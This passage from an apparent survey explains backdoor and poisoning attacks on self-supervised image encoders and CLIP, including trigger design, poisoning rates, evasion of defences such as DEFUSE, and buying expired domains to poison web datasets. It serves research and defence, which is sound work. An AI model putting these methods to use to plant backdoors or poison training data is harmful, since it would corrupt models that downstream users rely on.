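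Saha and colleagues concluded that the trigger has to survive in both views of an image for the attack to work, and that the encoder then learns it as part of the target class's usual context. They tested another explanation, that the attack works when a random crop removes the square from one view, because the loss then pulls a view with the trigger towards a plain Rottweiler. When they placed the trigger in only one of the two views, false positives with MoCo v2 dropped from 461 to 52. The count was 47 when they also added randomly chosen images with the trigger in both views, so that the encoder would learn to recognise it. The simplest way for the encoder to match a view that has the square with one that doesn't is to ignore the square, just as it learns to ignore a change of colour.

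**CTRL**, introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022), uses a trigger that is much more likely to survive cropping. Instead of adding a square, the attacker writes the picture's colour channels as sums of wave patterns of different frequencies, slightly strengthens a few of the waves, and converts the result back to pixels. The waves repeat across the whole picture, so any crop still contains them, and they are hard to see because people are not very sensitive to small changes in colour. As in SSLBackdoor, the poisoned images all belong to the target class. The attacker needs a small supply of these images but no knowledge of the encoder or the training method. At test time, the attacker can use a stronger version of the trigger than the one in the training data.

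Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model. Suppose the embedding of a poisoned image x\* is a mixture of the embedding of the clean image x and that of the trigger r:

f(x\*) = (1 − β) · f(x) + β · f(r),

where β is the trigger's share. The similarity of two views of the poisoned image is then

f(x\*) · f(x\*⁺) = (1 − β)² f(x) · f(x⁺) + β² f(r) · f(r⁺) + β(1 − β) [ f(x) · f(r⁺) + f(r) · f(x⁺) ].

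Increasing the first term trains the encoder to recognise the object in both views, and increasing the second trains it to recognise the trigger. The third term compares the trigger with the object. Because training increases the whole sum, it also pulls the trigger's embedding, f(r), towards the target class. If the trigger is later added to a picture of a cat, the picture's embedding is partly f(r), which moves it towards the target class.

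The weight β(1 − β) is zero when the encoder doesn't detect the trigger (β = 0) or detects only the trigger (β = 1), and it is largest at β = 0.5. If the model is right, an attacker can make the trigger too strong, which doesn't happen with a labelled dataset.

However, the formula holds only if the encoder represents the trigger, and training does little to make it do so unless both views contain the trigger. If only one view had the trigger, the formula would give a term β · f(r) · f(x⁺), which links trigger and class even more directly, yet Saha and colleagues found that such training barely creates a backdoor.

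At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, CTRL had an ASR of 85.3% with SimCLR, 61.9% with BYOL and 74.9% with SimSiam, another method without negative pairs. SSLBackdoor's randomly placed square had ASRs between 33.2% and 53.1%. When Li and colleagues fixed the square in the lower right corner, its ASR was about 11%, no better than chance on ten classes, because random crops usually remove or distort a corner. CTRL was less effective on ImageNet-100, with ASRs between 20.4% and 39.2%. In their introduction, Li and colleagues claim an ASR of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, which is higher than any figure in this comparison.

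**BYOL** removes the second half of SimCLR's loss. It has no x⁻ and no softmax. One network, with a small extra network q on top, predicts the embedding that a second network gives to the other view:

ℓ = ‖ q(f_θ(x)) − f_ϑ(x⁺) ‖².

Both vectors have length one, so the loss equals two minus twice their cosine similarity. The second network's weights ϑ are a slow-moving average of the first network's, which helps stop both networks from giving every image the same embedding.

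Like SimCLR, BYOL pulls views of the same image together, but it doesn't push different images apart. In SimCLR, the five poisoned images in a batch are negatives for one another, so training pushes them apart although they share a trigger. The results don't settle whether the lack of this push makes BYOL easier to attack. Under SSLBackdoor, BYOL had about three times as many false positives as MoCo v2. Under CTRL, it was less vulnerable than SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and more vulnerable on ImageNet-100. Negative pairs are evidently not needed for a backdoor, and their effect on its strength depends on the trigger and the data.

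### A comparison on the same poison

Attacks on classifiers and encoders usually differ in trigger, dataset and poisoning rate as well as in the loss. Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with CTRL's, held most of these constant in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, either with labels or with SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo, always at a 1% poisoning rate. They trained the classifiers for 20 epochs and the encoders for 500, so that both reached similar clean accuracy.

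They used a 5 × 5 pixel patch and CTRL's frequency trigger under both kinds of training. With these triggers, they poisoned only correctly labelled images of the target class, so most of the comparison is between clean-label attacks. For classifiers only, they also used a third trigger, which a generative model creates separately for each image. Its clean-label version worked badly, so they poisoned images of all classes and gave them false labels.

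A 1% poisoning rate is 500 images on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the target class, but in a dataset with 100 equal classes it is the size of a whole class.

On CIFAR-10, the supervised attacks had ASRs between 31.5% and 99.2%, and the frequency trigger had ASRs between 61.5% and 98.3% under the three contrastive methods. The ranges were also similar on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, the supervised ASRs were all above 84%, while the contrastive ones were between 42% and 48%.

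The loss on poisoned images dropped quickly under supervised training, but under contrastive training it fell at about the same pace as the loss on clean images. Another experiment suggests that the loss function causes this difference. Li and colleagues took a SimCLR encoder that already had a backdoor, added a classifier, and trained both on 50 clean labelled images per class plus 50 newly poisoned ones from the target class. The loss on the poisoned images again fell much faster than the loss on clean ones.

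To measure how far the encoder mixes poisoned images with clean ones, Li and colleagues defined an **entanglement ratio**. They took equal numbers of images from every class and treated poisoned images as one more class. For 1,000 other clean images of the target class, they found the nearest neighbours in the collection and calculated

ER(c) = average share of an image's k nearest neighbours that belong to class c.

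In the supervised networks, poisoned images made up no larger a share of a clean target image's neighbours than images from any unrelated class did, so the poisoned and clean images stayed separate even though they had the same label. In the contrastive encoders, poisoned images made up a far larger share than unrelated classes did. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of a clean target image's neighbours were poisoned, and about the same share were clean images of its own class. An even spread over all the classes would give each about 1%.

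Features for the trigger and the object also develop together across the network's layers. Li and colleagues cut a SimCLR encoder off at different depths and trained a classifier on what remained. From the shallowest cut to the deepest, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and the ASR from 15.2% to 86.4%. There was no depth at which the encoder recognised objects well but hadn't yet connected the trigger with the target class.

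The prediction that a trigger can be too strong held up. As Li and colleagues increased the frequency trigger's strength, the supervised ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there. The contrastive ASR rose to about 100% and then fell sharply. The patch gave the same result on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide:

| Width of the patch in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
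| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the ASRs for a five-pixel patch are 33.2%, 49.2% and 53.1%, so the individual values are unreliable, but the rise and fall is much larger than that discrepancy. A model unaffected by the trigger would have an ASR of about 10%. The zeros therefore mean that the encoder responds to large patches but maps the patched images away from the target class.

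Li and colleagues' explanation is that the trigger connects poisoned images with one another, while the visible object connects them with clean images of the target class. If the patch covers too much of the object, the second connection breaks. This doesn't stop a supervised attack, because the shared label connects every poisoned image to the class. They also estimated how much of the clean image's information remained in the poisoned image's features. For the supervised attack, this fell to its minimum as the ASR reached 100%, but the contrastive attack worked best when some of that information remained.

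### Supervised defences on contrastive poison

Li and colleagues then ran defences designed for classifiers against both kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates images with unusually low loss, found 92.8% of the supervised frequency poison but only 2.4% of the contrastive poison when it set aside 1% of the data. Their results for the two shared triggers allow a closer comparison:

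| Defence and measure | Patch, supervised | Patch, contrastive | Frequency, supervised | Frequency, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning: poison found, setting aside 1% of the data | 93.6% | 0.8% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn: poison found at a 1% false-positive rate | 71.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| STRIP: poison found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.4% | 0.8% | not reported | 1.1% |
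| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index, suspicious above 2 | 4.57 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.72 |

SCAn looks for a class whose features are better described as a mixture of two groups than as one. The contrastive results in the table are for SimCLR wherever Li and colleagues name the method.

The first row is the clearest evidence that the training loss matters, since the trigger makes hardly any difference. The contrastive loss still gives some indication of which images are poisoned. The 5% of images that Anti-Backdoor Learning set aside included 39.6% of the frequency poison, about eight times what random selection would catch. About 300 poisoned images remained in the training data, far too many for a defence that depends on removing them.

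Switching from supervised to contrastive training cut SCAn's detection rate by more than half on the frequency trigger, but only slightly on the patch trigger. Entanglement therefore doesn't defeat every method that examines features.

Neural Cleanse flagged only the supervised patch backdoor. It missed both contrastive backdoors and the supervised frequency backdoor, which scored 1.47, below the threshold of 2, although Li and colleagues write that it detected the supervised ones. Neural Cleanse searches for small patterns, and a frequency change covers the whole picture, so part of its failure is unrelated to contrastive training. The patch is a fairer test of the training method, which seems to explain why the contrastive patch scored only 1.09.

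STRIP's detection rate depends more on the labels than on the loss. It detected only 2.4% of the clean-label patch poison under supervised training, hardly better than the 0.8% it detected under contrastive training. When Li and colleagues used false labels in the supervised attack, it detected 30.6%, and 59.8% at a 2% false-positive rate. STRIP relies on a trigger that overrides everything else in the picture, and clean-label poison doesn't require the network to learn such a trigger, whatever the training loss. Comparing contrastive poison only with falsely labelled poison would therefore make this weakness look like an effect of contrastive training.

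Activation clustering also failed, even though Li and colleagues gave it labels a victim would not normally have. The target class split into two clusters less clearly than some clean classes did. Fine-pruning removed the supervised frequency backdoor after deleting about 240 neurons, with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy. On the contrastive backdoor, pruning lowered the ASR and clean accuracy together until almost no neurons remained.

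Contrastive poison attacks the first stage of the DBD defence, which trains an encoder without labels. DBD later discards images that the classifier is unsure about, but Li and colleagues found that the classifier was as confident about poisoned images as about clean images of the target class.

Using the trained encoder for a different task does not remove the backdoor either. Li and colleagues trained encoders on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on top of them. With SimCLR, accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones. The classifier assigned most triggered images to a single wrong class, which the attacker could not choose in advance.

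### Defences suited to contrastive poison

The embeddings of poisoned images are hard to separate from those of the target class by location, but they are unusually close together. On a scale of average distance where the tightest group scores 0 and the most widely separated pair of groups scores 1, the distance within the group of triggered images was 0, and within every clean class it was at least 0.56. Li and colleagues therefore searched the training images' embeddings for the densest clusters, removed the images in them, and trained a new encoder.

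This worked, though it was sensitive to the settings. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN removed 96.6% of the poison along with 10.2% of the clean images, and the new encoder's ASR was 13.3%. A stricter definition of a cluster kept nearly all the clean images but removed only 80.1% of the poison, which left an ASR of 43.8%. When the attacker poisoned 5% of the data, removing 97.8% of the poison still left about 55 poisoned images and an ASR of 59.8%. A slower algorithm, OPTICS, detected 99.6% of the poison at the 1% rate with no false positives, but took an hour and a half instead of about ten seconds. CIFAR-10 is small, so the running time would be much longer on web-scale data.

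A defender without the data can prune the encoder using its weights alone. Li and colleagues tried a method that estimates how strongly each channel, or group of features, can amplify a small change in its input, and deletes the most sensitive channels. It cut the ASR to 14.3% with a clean accuracy of 80.4%, but the range of suitable thresholds was much narrower than for supervised backdoors. Pruning also reduced the ASR from 43.8% to 12.6% after the badly tuned filter had let a fifth of the poison through. All these methods assume that the attacker hasn't adjusted the poison to avoid them, for example by spreading out the embeddings of triggered images.

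Saha and colleagues proposed distillation, in which a new encoder is trained on clean images to reproduce the poisoned encoder's similarity scores between images. Because the clean images don't contain the trigger, the new encoder doesn't learn to copy the response to it. With a quarter of ImageNet-100 as clean data, the average number of false positives fell from 1,683 to 38, but clean accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With 5% of the dataset, clean accuracy was 32.1%.

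A defender who knows that the trigger is a patch can search for it more directly. PatchSearch, introduced in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023), trains a model on the suspect data, uses it to search the images for poison, removes what it finds and trains again. In one experiment, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 38.2% to 63.7%, close to the 64.6% of a model trained without poison. CTRL's trigger is a frequency pattern, so there is no patch for this method to find.

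### Masked autoencoders

Some encoders learn from unlabelled images without comparing views. A masked autoencoder hides many of the small squares, or patches, that make up a picture, encodes the visible ones, and uses a second network to fill in the rest. Its basic loss is the average squared error over the set H of hidden patches:

ℓ = (1/|H|) · Σ_{i in H} ‖ x̂_i − x_i ‖²,

where x_i contains the true pixels of patch i and x̂_i the reconstruction. The second network is usually discarded after training.

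Saha and colleagues ran SSLBackdoor on a masked autoencoder with the same ten pairs of class and trigger. The backdoor was present for some classes but weak. The average number of false positives rose from 13 to 82, but 82 is an ASR of less than 2%. The highest counts were 291 for gas masks and 180 for ambulances. Averaged over the ten poisoned models, accuracy on triggered images was about 55%, no lower than for the clean model.

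The reconstruction loss may explain this. If a hidden patch contains part of the trigger, the model can best predict its pixels by continuing whatever part of the trigger is still visible, which requires no information about dogs. If the trigger is visible and the dog is hidden, the trigger helps the model guess that the picture contains a Rottweiler. But the loss depends on exact pixel values, and the trigger reveals little about the dog's position, size or lighting. Any visible part of the dog would be more useful. Nothing in the loss pulls the embeddings of two poisoned Rottweiler images together or moves either towards a clean one, so the link between the trigger and the class helps only slightly with reconstruction.

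The experiment doesn't establish that the loss made the attack weaker against masked autoencoders. Masked autoencoders performed badly with a simple classifier on fixed embeddings, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder on 1% of the labelled data, all of it clean. They note that this fine-tuning could itself have weakened the backdoor. The masked autoencoder was also a vision transformer, while the encoders that matched views were ResNet-18s. The attack also failed on Jigsaw and RotNet, which don't match views either and weren't fine-tuned this way. This favours the loss explanation, but those encoders had clean accuracies of only about 20%.

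A randomly placed square was also designed for methods that match views. An attacker could instead design a trigger for reconstruction, and one spread over the picture, like CTRL's, would usually remain partly visible after masking. The small effect in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that masked training is a defence, especially since an attacker who controls the training can add a different loss.

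### Checking an encoder against other models

Two defences from 2026 examine triggered inputs rather than the training set. Both rely on the mismatch that a backdoor creates between an image's content and its embedding. For example, a backdoored encoder gives a triggered image of a cat the embedding of a Rottweiler, but an independent model can still recognise the cat.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, turn the embedding back into a picture. They adapt a public image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to accept the suspect encoder's embeddings in place of a text prompt. They give an image to the encoder, have the generator draw a new picture from the embedding, and compare the two with a separate public encoder, DINOv2. The score is

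s(x) = cosine similarity of φ(x) and φ(x̂),

where φ is DINOv2 and x̂ is the generated picture. Comparing pixels would not work, because an embedding doesn't record where everything was in the original, and even a good reconstruction may show the animal in a different pose. By default, the method flags an image when the score is below 0.1.

The defender does not need to know about the attack or the encoder's training data, but does need the generator, an uncompromised DINOv2 and ordinary images for adapting the generator. These images need not all be clean, since adding up to 30,000 poisoned ones, about 3.3% of the total, made little difference.

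DEFUSE found 85.2% of SSLBackdoor's triggered images, and 81.0% of the images it flagged were triggered (its precision). For CTRL, it found 75.5% with a precision of 77.0%. A detector based on local density, which Chen and colleagues describe as designed for CLIP, did no better than guessing on these two attacks, though it was excellent at detecting a backdoor planted in CLIP with false captions. This is some evidence that a defence for one type of contrastive training may not work for another.

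The precision depends on how common triggered images are. Detectors that performed no better than chance had a precision of about 50% in this test, so roughly half the images must have carried a trigger. DEFUSE's results on SSLBackdoor then imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of clean images. At that rate, if only 1% of a dataset were poisoned, just one in 25 flagged images would be poisoned. Chen and colleagues tested the defences on such a dataset and let each discard up to 10% of the data. None of them, including DEFUSE, effectively filtered any attack except the one with false captions. Training an extra classifier on 10,000 clean images greatly improved detection. PatchSearch, for example, then found 98.3% of SSLBackdoor's poisoned images, up from 23.1%.

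An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add noise to a triggered image so that it matches its reconstruction better. This reduced the AUROC, the probability that DEFUSE ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before the check brought it back to 0.90.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings directly rather than pictures. Its name comes from the hypothesis that large models trained independently on different data come to represent the world in similar ways. The defence gives each image to the suspect encoder and to two trusted ones, SigLIP2 and DINOv2. A small network learns from clean images to distinguish embeddings of the same image from embeddings of different images. Its output, called the energy, is high when the embeddings don't match. A second network repairs an embedding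 by moving it, step by step, towards one that is consistent with the trusted encoders' embeddings.

Chen and colleagues prove that for an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matched embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the trusted ones (how much each reveals about the other). The more the encoders agree on clean images, the easier it is to notice a mismatch. But the theorem covers embeddings of randomly chosen other images, whereas triggered embeddings all gather near one class, so the result makes detection plausible without guaranteeing it.

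They tested the method on seven attacks against image-only encoders, including SSLBackdoor and CTRL. Without a defence, the average ASR was 99.18%, so SSLBackdoor must have been far more effective than in its original experiments. The defence reduced the average to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. Clean accuracy was 77.47%, slightly higher than before the defence.

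The defence relies on its reference encoders being clean. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues used four of them and let the attacker compromise some. With all four intact, the ASR was 0%. Compromising any one encoder other than SigLIP2 left it at 0%, but compromising SigLIP2 alone raised it to 25.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 62.5% to 32.7%. Compromising both SigLIP2 and DINOv2, the pair used in the standard version, gave an ASR of 70.3%.

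The defender must also have a reason to keep the suspect encoder. Someone starting from scratch could build on SigLIP2 or DINOv2 instead. The Platonic Defense is more useful to someone whose classifier or other software already depends on the suspect encoder's embeddings, since the repaired embeddings fit the existing system. The repair adds running time because each embedding passes through the repair network dozens of times. In a test of faster settings, 36 passes gave the best accuracy on triggered images, while the fastest settings worked against one attack and failed against another.

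## Poisoning CLIP with false captions

CLIP trains on images paired with captions, so an attacker can falsify the captions, which is not possible when the training images are unlabelled. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis were the first to attack training on image-caption pairs, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. To plant a backdoor, their attacker adds a small checkerboard patch to varied photographs and gives each one a caption that mentions the target, such as "basketball".

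A false caption still gives the attacker less control than a false label. As with image-only encoders, the attacker can only move the embeddings of triggered images, here towards those of basketball captions, and hope that the victim's classifier labels that region "basketball". The classifier may be zero-shot, in which case it picks the description, such as "a photo of a basketball", whose embedding is closest to the image's. It may instead be a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of labelled images.

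### A batch of four pairs

A small example with invented similarities shows how the contrastive loss moves the poisoned image's embedding. The first pair in the batch is poisoned and matches a photograph of a dog with the patch with a caption about a basketball. The other three pairs have correct captions and show a dog, a basketball match and a train. Each cosine similarity is divided by a temperature of 0.1, so a similarity of 0.3 becomes a score of 3.

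| Image | False basketball caption | Dog caption | Real basketball caption | Train caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched dog, before | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Patched dog, after | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Basketball match | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Train | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At first, the model gives the false caption a probability of

e¹ / (e¹ + e³ + e¹ + e¹) = 2.7 / 28.2 = 9.6%,

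so the loss for picking the patched dog's caption is −log 0.096, or 2.34. The dog caption gets 71%. The symmetric loss averages eight such terms in a batch of four, and comes to 0.85.

The gradient has the same form as a classifier's, so training pulls the patched dog image towards the false caption with a strength of 0.90. It pushes the image away from the dog caption with a strength of 0.71, and from each of the other two with a strength of 0.10. The dog caption is unpoisoned and happens to describe what the picture shows. If another unrelated caption had replaced it, also with a similarity of 0.1, all four captions would have had a probability of 25%. The pull would have been 0.75, and no caption in the batch would have pushed the image away from dogs in particular.

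After the move, the false caption has a probability of 61%, its loss is 0.49, and the batch loss is 0.42. The real basketball caption's loss rises from 0.34 to 0.49 because the patched dog now matches that caption more closely. That caption now also pushes the patched dog away more strongly than any other, because it counts as a wrong answer for the dog picture even though it describes the attacker's target. In a batch of 1,024 random pairs, few captions mention basketball, so this effect should be weak.

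### Which encoder moves

The loss can also fall without helping the attacker. Suppose the patched dog's embedding stays where it was and the false caption's embedding moves until its similarity is 0.3 to both dogs and 0.1 to the other two pictures. The batch loss drops from 0.85 to 0.58, but the image encoder still embeds the patched dog as a dog. The only change is that one sentence about basketball has an odd embedding. Moving the image gives a lower loss here, but only because of the similarities chosen for the example. Training may also move both embeddings part of the way.

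Carlini and Terzis deal with this by using many different captions. In their targeted poisoning, the attacker pairs one picture with a set of captions about the target. Training could move every caption's embedding towards the picture's, but it is simpler to move the picture's embedding. In a backdoor attack the pictures also differ and share only the patch, so learning to respond to the patch lowers the loss on every poisoned pair at once. No single change to the captions' embeddings would fit all the pairs, since one caption about basketballs may be paired with a dog and another with a train. These captions also come from the training set, where training on their original pictures keeps moving their embeddings back towards those of basketballs.

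The attacker can build the caption set by searching the dataset for the target word. This picks up some misleading captions, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but most are good enough. Alternatively, the attacker can use the 80 description templates from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which assumes that the attacker knows how the victim will use the model. The backdoor experiments use only captions from the dataset.

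In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) tested which encoder carries the backdoor. They reproduced the attack on a CLIP model with OpenAI's public weights, then paired each of its encoders with a clean one and classified CIFAR-10 images. The ASR was 99.99% with a poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder. The reverse pairing gave 9.9%, which is about chance for ten classes. The swap works because the poisoned and clean versions started from the same trained model, so their embeddings still match. Carlini and Terzis trained from scratch, so their encoders can't be swapped this way. The result therefore supports their account but doesn't test it directly.

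*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He et al., 2022) describes a targeted attack on image search that pairs captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on data with 125 of these false pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.08%. Searches with new sheep captions then returned an aeroplane among the top five results 86% of the time, compared with 9% for randomly chosen captions. The attack can succeed whether poisoning changes the embeddings of the sheep captions or those of the aeroplane pictures. Yang and colleagues report that both encoders are vulnerable but that poisoning affects them differently.

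Planting a trigger phrase in the text encoder seems harder. Carlini and Terzis say they could poison the text encoder but give no figures. Xiang and colleagues reproduced ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons captions, and found that putting its trigger in a search query did not reliably promote the target. They got a strong text backdoor (99.1% success rate) only by training the text encoder directly, which requires control of the model.

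### How often the attack works

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP on two datasets of captioned images from the internet, Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million images, and a 15-million-image subset of YFCC. They used a ResNet-50 image encoder and a batch size of 1,024. In the targeted poisoning experiments, each attack tried to make the zero-shot classifier assign one randomly chosen image to a randomly chosen class from the 1,000 in ImageNet. At a poisoning rate of 0.0001%, the classifier chose the attacker's class 40% of the time on Conceptual Captions, with three poisoned pairs, and 20% of the time on the YFCC subset, with 15.

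A backdoor needs more poisoned images because it has to work on pictures the model has never seen. Carlini and Terzis poisoned between 150 and 1,500 images in Conceptual Captions and trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. At 0.01%, or 300 images, the zero-shot attack success rate was about 50%. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on clean images. At the 0.01% rate, only about one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair, so two poisoned pairs rarely appear in the same batch, where each would serve as a negative example for the other.

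In the embeddings, the patch outweighs the rest of the picture. Two natural images have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, while two images with the patch have a similarity of 0.78. Carlini and Terzis turned this into a cheaper measure of the backdoor's strength, the backdoor z-score:

z = (average similarity of triggered pairs − average similarity of natural pairs) / standard deviation for natural pairs.

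The printed formula for the z-score divides by the variance, but the reported values fit division by the standard deviation. A similarity of 0.78 is about five standard deviations above normal. The z-score is informative because the chance that two images share a class rises steeply with their similarity, but it doesn't measure whether that class is the attacker's target.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the attack on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that were still online. With "banana" as the target and a ResNet-50, a poisoning rate of 0.01% gave an ASR of 100%. The false captions seem to explain at least part of the difference from the original 50%, because they followed description templates like those in the zero-shot classifier. Training therefore moved triggered images towards almost the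 same sentences that the test used. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, reached 99.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Less conspicuous triggers also needed a rate of 0.1% on the ResNet-50, where blending in a cartoon gave an ASR of 75.9% and slightly warping the image gave 83.8%.

### The gap between zero-shot classifiers and linear probes

In Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks, the linear probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. With backdoors, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable while the linear probe was not, a difference they don't explain.

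The gap may arise because the two classifiers use different reference points. The poisoned pairs move a triggered image towards basketball captions, and a zero-shot classifier measures the image's distance to similar captions. A linear probe instead learns its boundaries from photographs of basketballs, and the attack doesn't require triggered images to land near those. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the poisoned images in their models formed a tight group far from the clean data. But the explanation is untested and doesn't account for why targeted poisoning shows no gap.

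The gap also does not appear in every experiment. In Xiang and colleagues' reproduction, the ASR was close to 100% for both the zero-shot classifier and a classifier trained on the image embeddings. They started from a fully trained vision transformer and had to separate only ten classes, so there were fewer non-target classes to which a triggered image could be assigned. The trigger had almost no effect on the same model in an image-text retrieval test, with a score of 0.0001.

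### Patch, model and data size

Carlini and Terzis varied one factor at a time to find out what the backdoor depends on. They trained eight models for each setting and measured the z-score.

The best way to place the patch depends on the number of poisoned images. With 75 poisoned images, the z-score was 2.5 when the patch was always in the upper left corner, but almost zero when its position was random. Above about 300 images, random placement worked much better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test image. A model evidently needs more examples to recognise a pattern whose position varies, but learns a more general response once it has them.

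The attack failed with a patch of 2 × 2 pixels but worked with one of 4 × 4. It grew stronger as the patch grew to 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the picture's area, and may have begun to weaken at 32 × 32. A 32 × 32 patch still covers only 2% of the picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether a very large patch would defeat the attack, as it did with SimCLR.

Larger models were easier to attack. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor. With five million, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

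The most worrying result for web-scale training is that 300 poisoned images produced about equally strong backdoors whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75 images, the backdoor weakened only at 2 million pairs and above. Within this range, the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, so an attacker may not need proportionally more poison for a larger dataset. Carlini and Terzis couldn't afford to test backdoors on larger datasets.

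### Is CLIP easier to poison than a classifier?

Carlini and Terzis compare their poisoning rate of 0.01% with an average of about 1% for successful clean-label attacks in earlier work, and conclude that CLIP needs orders of magnitude less poison. But the two kinds of attack differ in what the attacker can do as well as in the training method. A clean-label attacker must leave the labels correct, while theirs can write false captions. The closest supervised equivalent is an attack with false labels, and some of those also need very little poison. Comparing rates also exaggerates the difference, since 0.01% of 3 million images is more images than 0.15% of CIFAR-10.

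| Attack | Training data | Label or caption | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended and similar triggers | about 600,000 labelled faces | false | about 50 | under 0.01% | above 90% |
| Turner and colleagues, adversarial perturbations | 50,000 labelled photographs | correct | 75 | 0.15% | above 50% for half of the classes |
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million captioned images | false | 300 | 0.01% | about 50% |
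| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2.3 million captioned images | false | about 230 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2.3 million captioned images | correct | about 1,600 | 0.07% | 95% |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison because they use the same model, data and patch. For the clean-label attack, Huang and colleagues put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. This attack needed seven times as much poisoned data as the false-caption attack and was slightly less effective. On the vision transformer, the clean-label ASR was only 19%. Correct text therefore makes the attack harder under both losses. The supervised rows differ in trigger, number of classes and network, so we can't tell from the table which loss is easier to attack, but supervised attacks can also work at very low poisoning rates.

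### Getting poison into web data

A CLIP attack matters in practice only if the poisoned pairs reach somebody's training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that an attacker can do this cheaply by buying expired domain names. Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of captions and web addresses, and each new user downloads the pictures again. Anyone who buys an expired domain can decide which picture each of its addresses returns. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, and $1,000 a year would have bought at least 0.05%.

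The buyer can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can create a false pair by replacing the picture behind a caption, such as one about basketball. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the data. The CLIP model they trained on it misclassified the chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. A second attack, which tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both attacks were targeted poisoning. Carlini and colleagues didn't test a backdoor at this scale, so the evidence that one is feasible comes from the dataset-size experiment with 3 million pairs.

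The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and monitored requests for the images, which showed that people were still downloading LAION-400M at least ten times a month. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions, the one domain that fitted the pattern was serving advertisements. Their check of LAION-400M found nothing malicious either, but it covered only a sample of domains and ended in August 2022.

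A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the original file, would expose a replaced picture. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets they studied adopted their recommended checks, but three large ones released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. Hash checks also reject pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures had changed noticeably, and a strict check would have discarded all of them.

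Recent papers on defending CLIP still treat poisoning as a threat. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, repeat the poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0001% and assume an attacker who can insert both images and captions. An attacker who buys domains has less control than this, but one who publishes pages before a dataset's creators collect them could choose both the images and the captions.

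Changes in how developers prepare data may make false captions less useful to attackers. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), developers typically filter and clean CLIP-style datasets before training, and LAION-400M's creators used CLIP to discard images that didn't match their captions. But they ran that filter on the original pictures, so it offers no protection if an attacker later buys a domain that hosts some of them and replaces them. The victim would have to run the filter again after downloading.

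Replacing the captions is a greater obstacle. *No Safe Dose* (2026) uses photographs from LAION and other web collections with new captions written by a Gemini model, and *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes work that trains CLIP-like models on far fewer images with long, curated captions. Given a photograph of a patched dog, a captioning model will probably describe a dog, which removes the false pair. Recaptioning would not stop a clean-label attack, because a patched banana would still get a caption about a banana. Neither paper tests poisoning. For now, the domain attack remains cheap against anyone who downloads an old list of addresses and uses its captions.

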